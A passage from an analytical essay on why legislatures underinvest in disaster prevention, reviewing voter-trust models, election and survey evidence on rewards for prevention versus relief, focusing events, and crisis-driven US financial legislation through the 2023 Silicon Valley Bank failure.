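| Mayors who start the programme | 30 | 80 | 27% |
| Mayors who do not | 570 | 320 | 64% |

A mayor who starts the programme is much less likely to be honest than a challenger, so rational residents vote for the challenger. They re-elect a mayor who does nothing, because that mayor is slightly more likely to be honest than the challenger. So 890 of the 1,000 mayors keep their jobs after neglecting a programme that every town needed.

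Residents can have a reason to punish a mayor for doing something useful. By election day the money has been spent, and a vote cannot recover it or undo the programme. Residents are choosing who should run everything else for the next few years, so they care about what they can infer about the mayor from the spending.

If an honest mayor spends the money, she will probably lose her job, perhaps to someone worse. Most honest mayors foresee this and do nothing, so most of the mayors who do spend are self-serving, and the residents' suspicion is correct.

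The same town could do better if residents trusted mayors who spent the money. Every mayor could then start the programme, so residents could infer nothing about a mayor's motives from the spending and would have no reason to punish it. The problem is therefore partly that residents' expectations confirm themselves, and a campaign to teach people about floods would not change that.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that distrust has this sort of effect. In an experiment described in UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, the political scientist Talbot Andrews and colleagues had students play in groups of five for real money. Leaders knew the cost of preventing a simulated disaster and could exaggerate it to the citizens, who then decided how much to contribute. When leaders stood to gain from excess contributions, citizens trusted them less and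 gave less. The result suggests that people can oppose prevention because they distrust those in charge rather than because they are indifferent to the disaster, although a game among students cannot show how people vote.

The argument is most convincing for budgets, because officials can steal the money. It applies less directly to a law that makes companies pay for their own safety measures, although an official could still write the rules to favour friends. Gailmard and Patty had climate change and natural disasters in mind. The model should also apply to pandemic preparedness, which involves buying large quantities of supplies that may never be used.

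Fox and Van Weelden (2015), in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, reach a similar result by assuming that voters cannot see what the policymaker does and judge the policymaker's ability from how things turn out. If a crisis has a 1% chance of happening during a term, preparing for it has a 99% chance of making no visible difference, while the same effort spent on schools or roads would make one. A policymaker who wants to keep the job therefore neglects a crisis that is rare enough, even if it would be catastrophic. The model fits an engineered pandemic better than climate change, because voters can already see some of the effects of climate change.

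*Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) argues that sensible voters would often change their votes after a flood or drought that no politician caused, because the disaster gives them new information about the incumbent. A flood, for example, tests the levees and the evacuation plan, and voters can learn from the results without blaming anyone for the flood itself. Some political scientists have taken votes against the incumbent after such disasters as a sign of irrationality, but under these models such votes can also be rational.

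### Paying for a problem that may be trivial

In the example of the mayors, everyone agreed that the danger was real. Forand (2015), in *Useless Prevention vs. Costly Remediation*, studies a case in which only the people asking for money know how serious the danger is. In each period a principal, such as a legislature, sets a budget for an agent, such as a government agency. The agent can spend the money on solving the problem or divert it to its own benefit. A serious problem keeps causing disasters at random until someone has spent enough to fix it.

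The principal has two unattractive choices. It can pay for prevention, knowing that the agent will keep the money if the problem is trivial. Or it can hold the budget down and wait for a disaster, which does damage but proves that the need is real and so removes the agent's information advantage.

The trade-off is easy to see in a much simpler case than Forand's. Let *B* be the cost of fixing the problem, *D* the damage from one disaster and *p* the probability that the problem is serious. Paying now costs *B* whatever the truth is. If a serious problem causes exactly one disaster before the legislature pays to fix it, waiting costs *p*(*D* + *B*) on average. Paying now is therefore better when

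*p* > *B* / (*D* + *B*).

Suppose the fix costs $10 million and a disaster would cost $30 million. The legislature should pay now only if it thinks the problem is more than 25% likely to be serious. If it puts the chance at 20%, waiting is sensible, and a later disaster would not show that the decision was a mistake. If the disaster would cost $1 billion instead, the threshold falls to about 1%.

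A legislature can have good reasons to let some ordinary disasters happen. Those reasons are much weaker for a catastrophe, because one very large loss outweighs a great many wasted budgets. Waiting also assumes that the country will be able to fix the problem afterwards.

In Gailmard and Patty's model, voters know they are getting too little prevention but cannot safely reward more of it. In Forand's, holding back may be the best the principal can do with what it knows. Both problems come from hidden information, but they call for different kinds of information. Audits would help voters who doubt a politician's motives, while a legislature that doubts an agency's warnings needs independent experts to assess the danger.

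### Bad laws as well as missing ones

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, worries more about the laws that do pass. In *Regulating in the Dark* (2014), she argues that a financial crisis leads legislators to adopt "off-the-rack" solutions that policy entrepreneurs already favoured. These often do not fit the problem and can have harmful side effects. This could happen because voters want action at once, nobody yet knows exactly what went wrong, and the only bills ready to pass are those drafted earlier, perhaps for another purpose.

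The legal scholar John Coffee agrees with Romano that Congress tends to pass reforms after a crash, because he thinks only a catastrophic collapse can overcome the financial industry's resistance. But he takes a more favourable view of the results than Romano does.

If Romano is right, a legislature could pass too few laws before a crisis and poor ones after it. Her argument is a serious objection to the advice that Congress should legislate broadly whenever a crisis gives it the chance, because a broad law based on a wrong diagnosis does more damage than a narrow one. It is a weaker defence of inaction in quiet times, when legislators could study a problem properly. But acting in quiet times is difficult because Wilson's entrepreneurs often need a crisis to get anyone's attention.

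Peter Conti-Brown and Brian Feinstein doubt that Congress is as constrained as this suggests. In *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), they use case studies to describe a "flourishing of congressional experimentation" on financial subjects. Gould and Van Loo reply that some of the cases come from the 1930s, when Congress worked very differently, and that others involve laws that loosened rules or spent money. They add that major laws can be more achievable than people think and still be too rare.

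The reply is fair if the question is whether today's Congress can impose new duties on industry. But the laws that loosened rules also had to get past committees, party leaders and the Senate, so procedure cannot be the whole explanation, and interest groups must account for much of the difference. The spending laws also matter more outside finance, where money is a better substitute for rules.

The theories of lawmakers' incentives support Gould and Van Loo's view of which way Congress tends to err, but they don't show how far it errs. The work of Olson, Mayhew and Arnold is equally consistent with a bias that delays a law by six months and one that delays it by thirty years.

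The result in the mayors example depends heavily on the figures chosen. If 20% of honest mayors and 5% of self-serving ones started the programme, 86% of the mayors who started it would be honest, and residents would reward them. Real voters may be closer to this second case, since Gilens and colleagues report strong public support for prevention and for candidates who pursue it.

### When governments do invest

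Governments sometimes accept costs now for benefits decades later. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs studied how they do this by comparing pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. A government can pay each year's pensions from that year's taxes, or it can charge people more now and build up a fund. Jacobs identified three conditions that must hold before a government will choose to build up a fund.

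To adopt a policy with immediate costs and long-run benefits, a government has to be safe enough electorally to survive anger over those costs. Its leaders have to expect the policy to leave society better off in the long run, which depends on their ideas about how the world works as well as on evidence. The government also needs the institutional capacity to pass the policy over the objections of the organised groups that would pay for it.

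The second condition is easy to overlook because interest-group theory tends to assume that leaders know what a policy would achieve. A minister who is secure in office may still refuse to spend money on a risk whose size nobody can estimate. Pensions are an easier case than pandemics because actuaries can forecast how many people will retire, and those people will know whether they have received their money.

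Bussell (2025), in *Shocks and Politics*, examines preparation for floods, droughts and cyclones in ten African and three South Asian countries. Many of these countries have prepared more than the standard theory would predict. Bussell argues that leaders prepare when past disasters have affected many people and a strong opposition could exploit another failure. How well they prepare then depends on the state's capacity.

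Jacobs expects governments to invest when they are politically secure, whereas Bussell expects them to prepare when they are insecure. Both could be right, because the voters are judging different things. Voters may turn against a government over the cost of higher pension contributions, while in a cyclone zone they judge it against how the last cyclone was handled.

Bussell's argument that voters can judge preparedness relies heavily on their ability to compare a disaster with the last one. People who have lived through a badly handled cyclone have some idea of what the next one would do without preparation. When a severe cyclone approached the Indian state of Odisha in 2013, officials found that people in areas hit by a similar storm in 1999 left readily, days ahead, while people elsewhere were more reluctant and the authorities had to move some by force. This evidence is about evacuation,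 and Bussell only infers that experience might affect voting in the same way.

The theory is also clearly wrong about some cases. It predicts little preparation in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, which scores low on past exposure and state capacity in Bussell's data, yet the state ranks high on preparedness.

When a disaster has no precedent, voters have no earlier failure to remember. Bussell expects leaders to have only low to medium incentives to prepare for such a disaster, even when they face a strong opposition.

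## What voters reward and what legislators believe: election returns, surveys and experiments

Theories of elections allow for the possibility that politicians who spend money to prevent disasters will win votes, lose them, or see no effect. Using American election returns, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for prevention, even though a dollar of prevention saved about $15 in later damage.

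Gilens and colleagues dispute the common conclusion that voters do not want prevention. Large majorities in their surveys said they would rather prevent disasters than pay for relief. These results and the findings behind the earlier conclusion could both be correct, since people can want prevention without rewarding the politicians who provide it.

### Votes for relief

Healy and Malhotra used data from more than 3,000 counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided federal disaster programmes into relief and prevention, which they call preparedness. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Prevention included flood control, fire training and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes.

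Counties differ in many ways that affect both their votes and their disaster spending, and a popular president gains votes nearly everywhere. The two researchers therefore compared each county, in effect, with itself at other elections, after removing the national swing. They also adjusted for disaster damage and for the party's previous vote in the county.

When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points. On average, it took about $27,000 of relief to win one extra vote. Prevention spending had no detectable effect, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a reward as large as the one for relief.

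Federal spending followed these incentives. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on prevention, while disasters did $16.5 billion of damage a year. Relief grew from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 before the 2004 election. Excluding grants to fire departments, which were mostly a response to terrorism, prevention fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person over the same period. Counties that had voted for the president's party received more relief than others, but not significantly more prevention money.

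Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters did not reward spending on disaster preparedness. Even projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes, which suggests the problem was not that voters credited finished levees to the wrong president. Relief spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief spending over three years, so voters were not responding only to recent spending.

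The clearest difference was that relief payments to individuals won votes, while relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. Nearly all prevention spending is for shared purposes, and the 0.4% that went to individuals is too little to show whether prevention grants to households would win votes. Voters may therefore have been rewarding payments to individuals rather than relief in general. If so, calling them "myopic" is slightly unfair, because they also ignored public works after a disaster.

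### How a dollar comes to be worth $15

Healy and Malhotra compared each county's disaster damage in an election cycle with its prevention spending over the previous two cycles. A 1% increase in spending was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage.

Total damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, and 0.105% of that is about $49.4 million. Prevention spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so a 1% increase cost $6.7 million. The damage avoided in one cycle for each extra dollar was therefore

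$49.4 million / $6.7 million ≈ $7.37.

A levee continues to work after the next election, although it deteriorates, and later savings are worth less today. Healy and Malhotra assumed an interest rate of 4% and depreciation of 6% a year, which come to about 17% and 26% over four years. They divided the saving by 1.17 × 1.26, or about 1.47, for each cycle that passes. The first cycle's saving is then worth about $5.00 today, the second's $3.39 and the third's $2.30. Continued indefinitely, the series adds up to

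$7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15.

The result depends on the discount rate, though less than it would for a loss fifty years away. At 7% it would be about $11, and at 2% about $20. Statistical error matters more, because the margin of error on the 0.105% figure means the result could be anywhere from about $3 to about $27 at the original discount rate.

Even $3 would make prevention a good investment on average. But the figure describes projects the government had already funded, and it probably chose the most urgent ones first, so the next dollar would save less. Healy and Malhotra acknowledge this but still calculate that an extra dollar per person in the 2000 cycle, about $291 million in all, would have brought a net gain of roughly $4 billion.

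The estimate rests on frequent events such as floods and storms, so it is no guide to engineered pathogens or advanced AI.

### What the returns leave out

Election returns don't show whether voters dislike prevention or would like it if they knew about it. The federal government spent less than $2 per person on prevention over each three-year period, again excluding grants to fire departments, so probably few people noticed. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test this directly. They found no sign that the largest projects, which should be easier to notice, won any votes.

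One programme that tried to involve the public may have done better with voters. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million under Project Impact, and brought local businesses and leaders into the planning. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote was 1.9 points more favourable to the party in the recipients' counties than elsewhere. But FEMA chose the communities, so other differences between the counties might explain the gap.

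Disaster relief does not always win votes. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, yet the president's party lost heavily in the next two national elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered the mishandled rescue better than the money that followed, although the party had other troubles by then.

The results concern presidents, which is a more serious limitation for a study of legislatures. In a preliminary analysis of Senate elections, Healy and Malhotra again found that prevention spending had an effect close to zero, but their estimates were too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. Because members of Congress can attend the opening of a local flood wall, they might gain more from it than a president does.

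### Dividing $100 million

For *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) surveyed 2,618 Americans and asked them to divide an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. Among those who received no further information about either option, the median respondent gave 48% to preparation.

Bechtel and Mannino emphasise that the median respondent would spend less than half of the money on prevention. But they also report that the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on prevention from 1985 to 2010, so prevention received about 3% of the total. The median respondent would have raised that share about fifteenfold, and Gilens and colleagues reasonably read the same answers as evidence of public support for prevention.

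As an experiment, Bechtel and Mannino told a random third of their survey respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. These respondents gave an average of about $49.7 million to preparation, compared with $44.4 million in the group given no information. The effect was similar for Republicans and Democrats. People had therefore at least somewhat underestimated what prevention could achieve.

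Still, an increase of about $5 million is modest for people who have just read that preparation could have avoided 93% of the cost of a famous disaster. Some may not have believed the 93% figure. Others may have thought that disasters will happen anyway and that the government owes victims help, which is a sensible reason to keep money for relief.

In a second experiment, respondents read that a river flooded once every ten years and that a dam would reduce the damage from each flood by $20 million. Bechtel and Mannino randomly set the dam's cost at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. The dam would save an average of $2 million a year, so it would recover its cost in one year at the lowest price and seven at the highest, before discounting.

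On a scale from 10 to 100, average support was 62.9 when the dam cost $14 million and 67.6 when it cost $2 million. The sevenfold difference in cost changed average support by less than five points. This suggests that many respondents were judging whether a dam was a good idea in general rather than comparing its costs and benefits.

Surprisingly, people who said a disaster had affected their household were no more willing to pay for prevention than others. Bechtel and Mannino found the same when they used records of damage and injuries in each person's county. Patience was a better predictor. The most patient respondents gave about two points more of the budget to preparation than the least patient, and their support for the dam was six or seven points higher.

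This need not conflict with Bussell's argument that past disasters lead governments to prepare. Someone who has lived through a flood may think the same of dams as before but be much angrier when the next evacuation fails.

### Large majorities for prevention

The most direct challenge to the idea that voters are short-sighted comes from two surveys by Gilens and colleagues, of 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. The researchers pre-registered both surveys, recording their main hypotheses in advance, but some of the analyses described below were not part of that plan. The respondents came from a commercial panel rather than a random sample of the population, although the researchers used quotas and weights to make them more representative.

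In a 2021 survey, 69% of respondents wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the opposite. The researchers had told them that more spending might require higher taxes. Most of Donald Trump's supporters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

People sometimes invent an opinion because a survey asks for one. To check for this, Gilens and colleagues asked respondents to write down their thoughts about disaster spending before the survey mentioned prevention or relief. Thirty per cent brought up prevention and 33% relief, so prevention was already on many people's minds.

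The researchers also tested whether counterarguments would change people's views. Respondents rated nine reasons for putting prevention first and ten for putting relief first, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for putting prevention first was 0.80 among people who had read only the arguments for it and 0.72 among those who had read both sides. The corresponding figures for putting relief first were 0.61 and 0.55. Respondents were not especially persuaded by the argument that officials might waste or steal prevention money.

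In a further test, respondents said whether they would vote to re-elect an imaginary governor who had either increased disaster spending or refused to. Those told of an increase were also told that higher taxes and cuts to other programmes had paid for it. Spending on prevention improved the governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending on relief did. It also raised the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

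This is almost the reverse of what Healy and Malhotra found, but the voters they studied had been through real disasters, and some had received money. The survey respondents received none and were only responding to a description of a governor. They were probably judging which policy was wiser, while the county returns also reflect gratitude for help.

The wording may also have favoured prevention. The survey defined it as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which makes success sound likely. Bechtel and Mannino used the phrase "preparing for disasters", and their respondents were more evenly divided. The questions also differed in other ways, so it is hard to say how much the wording mattered.

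Covid-19 may have influenced respondents' answers in 2021. By 2023, support for more prevention spending had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale and support for more relief by 3.0, but respondents still strongly preferred prevention, for natural disasters as well as epidemics. Gilens and colleagues cannot rule out a lasting effect of the pandemic, since neither survey predates it, though earlier work also suggests that people prefer prevention.

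Surveys also let people support a policy without paying for it, so the researchers looked at 11 disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures had referred to voters in general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. One more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%. The comparison shows that voters do not reject prevention more often than other proposals, but it cannot show that they like it better. Legislatures may also put a measure on the ballot only when they expect it to pass.

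California's Proposition 1E, a 2006 ballot measure that authorised $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, is the most informative case because Gilens and colleagues could compare the result with a poll. Shortly before the vote, 59.6% of likely voters with an opinion said they supported it, and 64.3% then voted for it. Healy and Malhotra note that it won 67% in Los Angeles County, which would receive little direct benefit from most of the spending. They add that experts had warned about the levees before Katrina, but the state took large-scale action only after it.

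Concern may not last, even among those most at risk. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and other flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed, and people may have worried less because repairs were under way, but these two factors probably don't fully explain such a large drop.

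### Doubt, trust and costs close to home

People who support prevention in general may not support a particular policy. Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews argue that people discount distant benefits largely because they are uncertain about them. Someone may care about 2050 as much as about next year and still oppose a policy because it might not work or a later government might abandon it. Bechtel and Mannino report that support for a long-term reform also depends on whether people trust the officials who will carry it out.

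This differs from impatience and has a different remedy. A legislature cannot easily make voters more patient, but it can give a programme to an agency that people trust, or make the programme harder for a later government to cancel.

The evidence on whether distrust reduces support for prevention is mixed. Bechtel and Mannino found no clear link between general political trust and support for prevention. Distrustful respondents in the surveys by Gilens and colleagues still preferred prevention to relief, which is a problem for Gailmard and Patty's theory that rational voters punish prevention. In the laboratory, though, distrust reduced contributions when leaders stood to profit. People may need a specific reason for suspicion before distrust affects their choices, and a general survey question does not provide one.

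Change Research's *When Disaster Strikes, Voters More Confident in Local Community* reports that only 34% of voters polled were confident in the federal government's disaster preparedness, compared with 55% for state governments. Confidence in the federal government was 63% among Republicans and 11% among Democrats. Part of the partisan gap probably depends on which party holds the White House. If so, each change of president could turn a different set of voters against the same long-term programme.

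Politicians risk more when voters can see a policy's drawbacks. In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2016), the political scientist Leah Stokes studied Ontario, Canada, where the provincial government had promoted wind power. The governing party lost 4% to 10% of the vote in places near wind turbines, and the effect extended about three kilometres from them. Most people in the province supported climate policy, but those living near a turbine were more likely to base their vote on the issue.

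Stokes's result fits Arnold's idea of traceability, since people who live beside a turbine can easily see it. Gilens and colleagues accept that opposition to climate measures can be strong when the personal costs are obvious, but they regard climate change as unusually polarised, which may explain some of the difference. However, the problem is not confined to climate policy, because a flood wall can also spoil a view and a safety rule can close a workplace. Respondents to a survey question about prevention in general have no specific harm to their own neighbourhood to object to.

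### What legislators think voters want

If voters favour prevention, politicians who want to be re-elected should provide more of it and advertise it. If they don't, the simplest explanation would be that they misjudge what voters think.

The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor (2022). It reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief, whereas voters want more money for both preparedness and relief. Legislators responded to what they believed voters wanted, but they were still more willing to spend on relief than on preparedness.

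Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor told members of the public how much their state spent on disaster prevention and relief, how this compared with the national average, and how much damage disasters had done there. On average, people thought their state should spend about six times as much on each. Their answers show enthusiasm for spending more than priorities, but they don't support the belief that voters care only about relief. State legislators also gave less weight to constituents' support for prevention than to their support for relief, so correcting legislators' mistaken belief about voters might not be enough to change how legislators vote.

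Politicians' beliefs about voters seem to matter in other policy areas too. Lior Sheffer and two colleagues (2023) gave more than 1,500 elected politicians a choice between short-term and long-term solutions to a local problem. Politicians who thought that voters cared about the long term were more likely to choose a long-term solution. The time left until the next election made no detectable difference, which fits poorly with the theory that elections by themselves make politicians short-sighted.

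The link could also run the other way. Politicians who already prefer long-term policies may assume that voters agree with them because it is convenient to believe so. Gilens and colleagues describe an experiment that avoids this problem. Researchers told a random group of local officials that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. These officials became more willing to support repairs, even though that required a substantial tax increase. This suggests that officials respond to what they expect the public to hear about.

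Politicians' pessimism about the public extends beyond disasters and the United States. King's College London describes a study in which researchers interviewed and surveyed national and regional politicians in several countries. The politicians tended to have a low opinion of voters' capabilities, and their beliefs followed a very similar pattern across countries.

Politicians may also make poor decisions for reasons unrelated to voters. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of non-politicians. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors of judgement. They were more attached to options presented as the status quo and more reluctant to give up on failing investments, and they also discounted future rewards differently. Attachment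 to the status quo is especially relevant to a new risk, because the status quo is usually that no law covers it.

### Voters, information or lawmakers' beliefs

Gilens and colleagues think that voters want prevention but seldom hear when politicians provide it. This could explain the election returns. Suppose that hearing about a governor's relief spending makes voters 1 percentage point more likely to support her, and hearing about her prevention spending makes them 3.3 points more likely, in line with the ratio from the survey.

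If 60% of voters hear about the relief, the governor gains 0.6 points. If only 5% hear about the prevention, she gains less than 0.2 points. A researcher looking at the returns would see a reward for relief and perhaps none for prevention, even though every voter preferred prevention. The rewards would be equal if about 18% of voters heard about the prevention. The shares of voters who hear about each are invented, but hurricane relief is national news and levee inspections usually aren't.

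The explanation fits the evidence from Project Impact and the experiment with local officials, but it fits less well with the finding that large prevention projects win no more votes than small ones. It also does not explain why politicians, who advertise almost everything they do, would stay silent about something so popular.

Mistaken beliefs could explain the silence. Legislators may see that prevention won no votes in past elections and conclude that the public does not want it. They then say little about prevention, so voters hear nothing, and the next election appears to confirm the belief. A legislator who reasons this way misjudges what voters prefer, although she is right that they have not rewarded prevention. If so, a poll may not change her mind, because real election results seem to support her view.

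Voters may sincerely prefer prevention but care more about other issues, such as prices or crime, when they choose a candidate. Respondents had little besides prevention on which to judge the imaginary governor. Real candidates have parties, records and opponents, and an opponent would probably mention the tax increase more often than the disaster that did not happen. Neither the surveys nor the ballot measures, on which voters decide one proposal at a time, can rule out that voters give other issues more weight when choosing candidates.

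Organised opponents may also be an obstacle, as Olson's theory would predict. A commenter on *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, compared the problem with gun control and health insurance, where American policy has long differed from majority opinion. In the same post, Tali Mendelberg, who co-authored the surveys, suggests that experts may still be able to influence public opinion on disaster prevention because it is much less polarised than climate policy.

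Legislatures probably struggle to act early because voters do not learn what politicians have done and legislators misjudge what voters would support, with each problem making the other worse. On balance, the evidence suggests that voters are not hostile to prevention. Ignorance of prevention's benefits is also unlikely to explain most of the problem, because telling people about those benefits changed their choices only modestly. The main uncertainty is how much voters would care if they did learn what politicians had done.

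Most of this research concerns public spending. A rule for laboratories or AI companies would have no visible cost for most voters, so it might not provoke the kind of local anger that Stokes found near wind turbines. Opposition would come mainly from the organisations that had to comply.

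## Visible disasters and the laws that follow them

Voters hear far more about disasters than about prevention. The American banking record partly supports the common theory that legislatures deal with a danger only after it has done visible harm. All three main banking crises between 1927 and 2010 led to new banking laws, but Congress passed most of its important banking laws at other times. Many disasters lead to no new law.

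### Focusing events and policy windows

A focusing event is a sudden, visible disaster or near miss that puts a neglected problem on the legislative agenda. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events. He later reported in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) that most such events change which issues dominate debate in their field. Groups that want a new law try to widen the discussion, while others try to contain it.

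John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why the opportunity is usually brief. Kingdon thought problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely independently. Officials may worry about a problem that nobody knows how to solve, while experts elsewhere promote a solution that no party wants. A policy window opens when the three coincide and closes when attention moves on. Advocates who already have a bill drafted can succeed quickly while it is open.

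The oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. According to Birkland, legislators had been deadlocked over such a law for fourteen years, and public outrage over the spill ended the deadlock.

Some harms attract far more attention than others. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on Birkland's book list media coverage, deaths and damage, the disaster's scope, and the number of groups that speak up as factors. Sudden events are easier for journalists to cover because they have a date and a place. Identifiable victims, striking pictures and a cause that people can name also help. The Alaskan spill had oil-covered birds, a ship and a company to blame. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 frightened people but left much less to photograph.

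These features can matter more than the number of deaths. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and led to new laws, whereas pollution from coal-fired power stations killed thousands of Americans every year, but no single day stood out as a disaster. A slow process sometimes produces a striking image, as when scientists mapped the ozone hole, but advocates cannot count on having one.

Disasters also differ in what people ask for afterwards. According to MIT OpenCourseWare notes on the same book, reducing future damage is the dominant issue in earthquake policy, while relief dominates hurricane policy. Birkland attributes the difference to a broad and cohesive coalition of earthquake specialists. But according to the same notes, witnesses testifying to Congress about a particular earthquake also talked mainly about relief. They focused on the federal programme for reducing earthquake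 hazards only when they had no specific event in mind. The specialists apparently kept prevention on the agenda between earthquakes, but attention turned to the victims when one struck.

### Counting the statutes

Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, tested her claim that financial crises invariably lead Congress to pass laws that increase regulation. She selected 25 laws that Congress passed between 1927 and 2010 from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's list of important banking laws. She counted a law as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during the crises of 1929–33, 1984–91 or 2007–10, or within two years afterwards. Ten of the 25 met this test.

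By this definition, 21 of the 84 years were crisis years. Congress passed at least one of the laws in 10 of the 21 crisis years (48%), compared with 12 of the other 63 (19%). The odds of a new law were nearly four times as high in a crisis year. Romano also reports that the crisis-driven laws cluster in time more than chance would explain, but this adds little because her definition already confines them to crisis years.

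Romano also counted words and phrases that usually impose a duty, such as "shall", "must" and "may not". Crisis-driven laws contained an average of 1,220 of these, and the others 339. Crisis-driven laws were also more complicated, with 612 conditional terms such as "if" and "unless", compared with 218 in the others. In the one or two years after a crisis-driven law, the number of restrictive and conditional words in banking regulations grew between 2.5 and 6.7 times as fast as after other laws.

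These are rough measures. A long statute contains more of most words, and in a group of ten laws, a single very long one can raise the average considerably. Some results also depend on the method. When Romano's regressions used growth rates instead of the number of words added, the effect of crisis-driven laws was no longer statistically significant, and she says she cannot explain why.

The three crises also had different effects. The number of restrictive words in banking regulations grew by about 12% a year around the Great Depression and 11% around the crisis of 2007–10, but only 2.4% around the savings and loan crisis of 1984–91, even though that crisis destroyed more than 2,000 lenders and led to six laws. It was more regional than the other two and occurred mostly under divided government, but Romano finds neither fact an entirely satisfactory explanation for the slower growth. From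 1961 to 1976 the number of restrictive words grew by about 10% a year, with no banking crisis and only one important banking law, so regulators can evidently tighten rules without a disaster.

Politics may explain part of the difference in content. Romano's *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* finds that more liberal Congresses tended to pass the crisis-driven laws. These Congresses might have passed stricter laws even without a crisis, but a crisis may also have helped elect them.

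In *Financial Crises and Legislation*, Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge (2022) instead judged a law's importance by its citations, applying the principle that search engines use to rank web pages. They tested the theory that Congress passes major financial laws only when crises arise. The theory fit securities laws, which govern the sale of shares and bonds, very well, but it fit banking laws much less well.

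The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Romano mainly asks whether crises lead to laws, while Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge ask whether major laws come only from crises. On Romano's own list, every crisis led to laws, but 60% of the laws came at other times. Romano does, however, consider the other study's list of statutes unsuitable for testing her claim.

Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge conclude that reformers should not wait for a crisis before proposing banking laws. This is good advice, but several of the laws passed in quiet times during the 1990s loosened rules, a change that banks will support in any year. A better precedent is the Financial Institutions Supervisory Act of 1966, which expanded regulators' enforcement powers without a crisis to prompt it.

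Neither study can count the crises that good laws prevented. If the 1966 law prevented a banking collapse in 1975, for example, that year would appear in the record simply as one without a crisis.

### From the crash of 1929 to the Dodd-Frank Act

Even after the stock market crash of October 1929, Congress took more than three years to begin passing the main reforms, and did so only after an election had given the Democrats the presidency and both chambers. The Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 regulated the sale and trading of shares and bonds. The Banking Act of 1933, often called the Glass-Steagall Act, barred commercial banks from underwriting securities and created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as a temporary agency, which another act made permanent in 1935.

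The next comparable burst of legislation followed the financial crisis of 2007–10. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a consumer protection agency and a council to watch for dangers to the financial system as a whole. It also required stricter oversight of banks with at least $50 billion in assets, including stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe downturn.

The crisis made the law possible, but the Senate passed the final bill by only 60 votes to 39. As Gould and Van Loo point out, the loss of a single vote would have stopped it. The supporters were 57 Democrats and allied independents, an unusually large group that voters had elected after the crisis began, and three Republicans.

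Opposition to the $50 billion threshold came largely from midsized banks, which argued that they did not endanger the whole system. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks with at least $100 billion. The bill had ten Democratic co-sponsors in the Senate, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *How 2018 Regulatory Rollbacks Set the Stage for the Silicon Valley Bank Collapse*. Gould and Van Loo report that a trade group spent $125,000 on advertisements thanking one senator for his help. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, two of the bill's major backers, failed in March 2023.

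### How far the rollback explains the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities sales. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to ask for over $100 billion more. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

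The Federal Reserve later calculated how the bank would have fared under the rules in place before the 2018 law and the regulators' 2019 changes replaced them. The liquidity ratio in the table compares the assets a bank can quickly turn into cash with the withdrawals it might face in a bad month. The capital ratio compares the owners' money available to absorb losses with the bank's assets, weighted by their risk.

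| | Rules in force in March 2023 | Older rules |
|---|---|---|
| First stress test by the Federal Reserve | 2024 | 2020 |
| Liquidity ratio, December 2022 | Not yet required | About 91%, or $8 billion short |
| Liquidity ratio, February 2023 | Not yet required | About 83%, or $14 billion short |
| Main capital ratio, end of 2022 | 12.1% | 10.4% |

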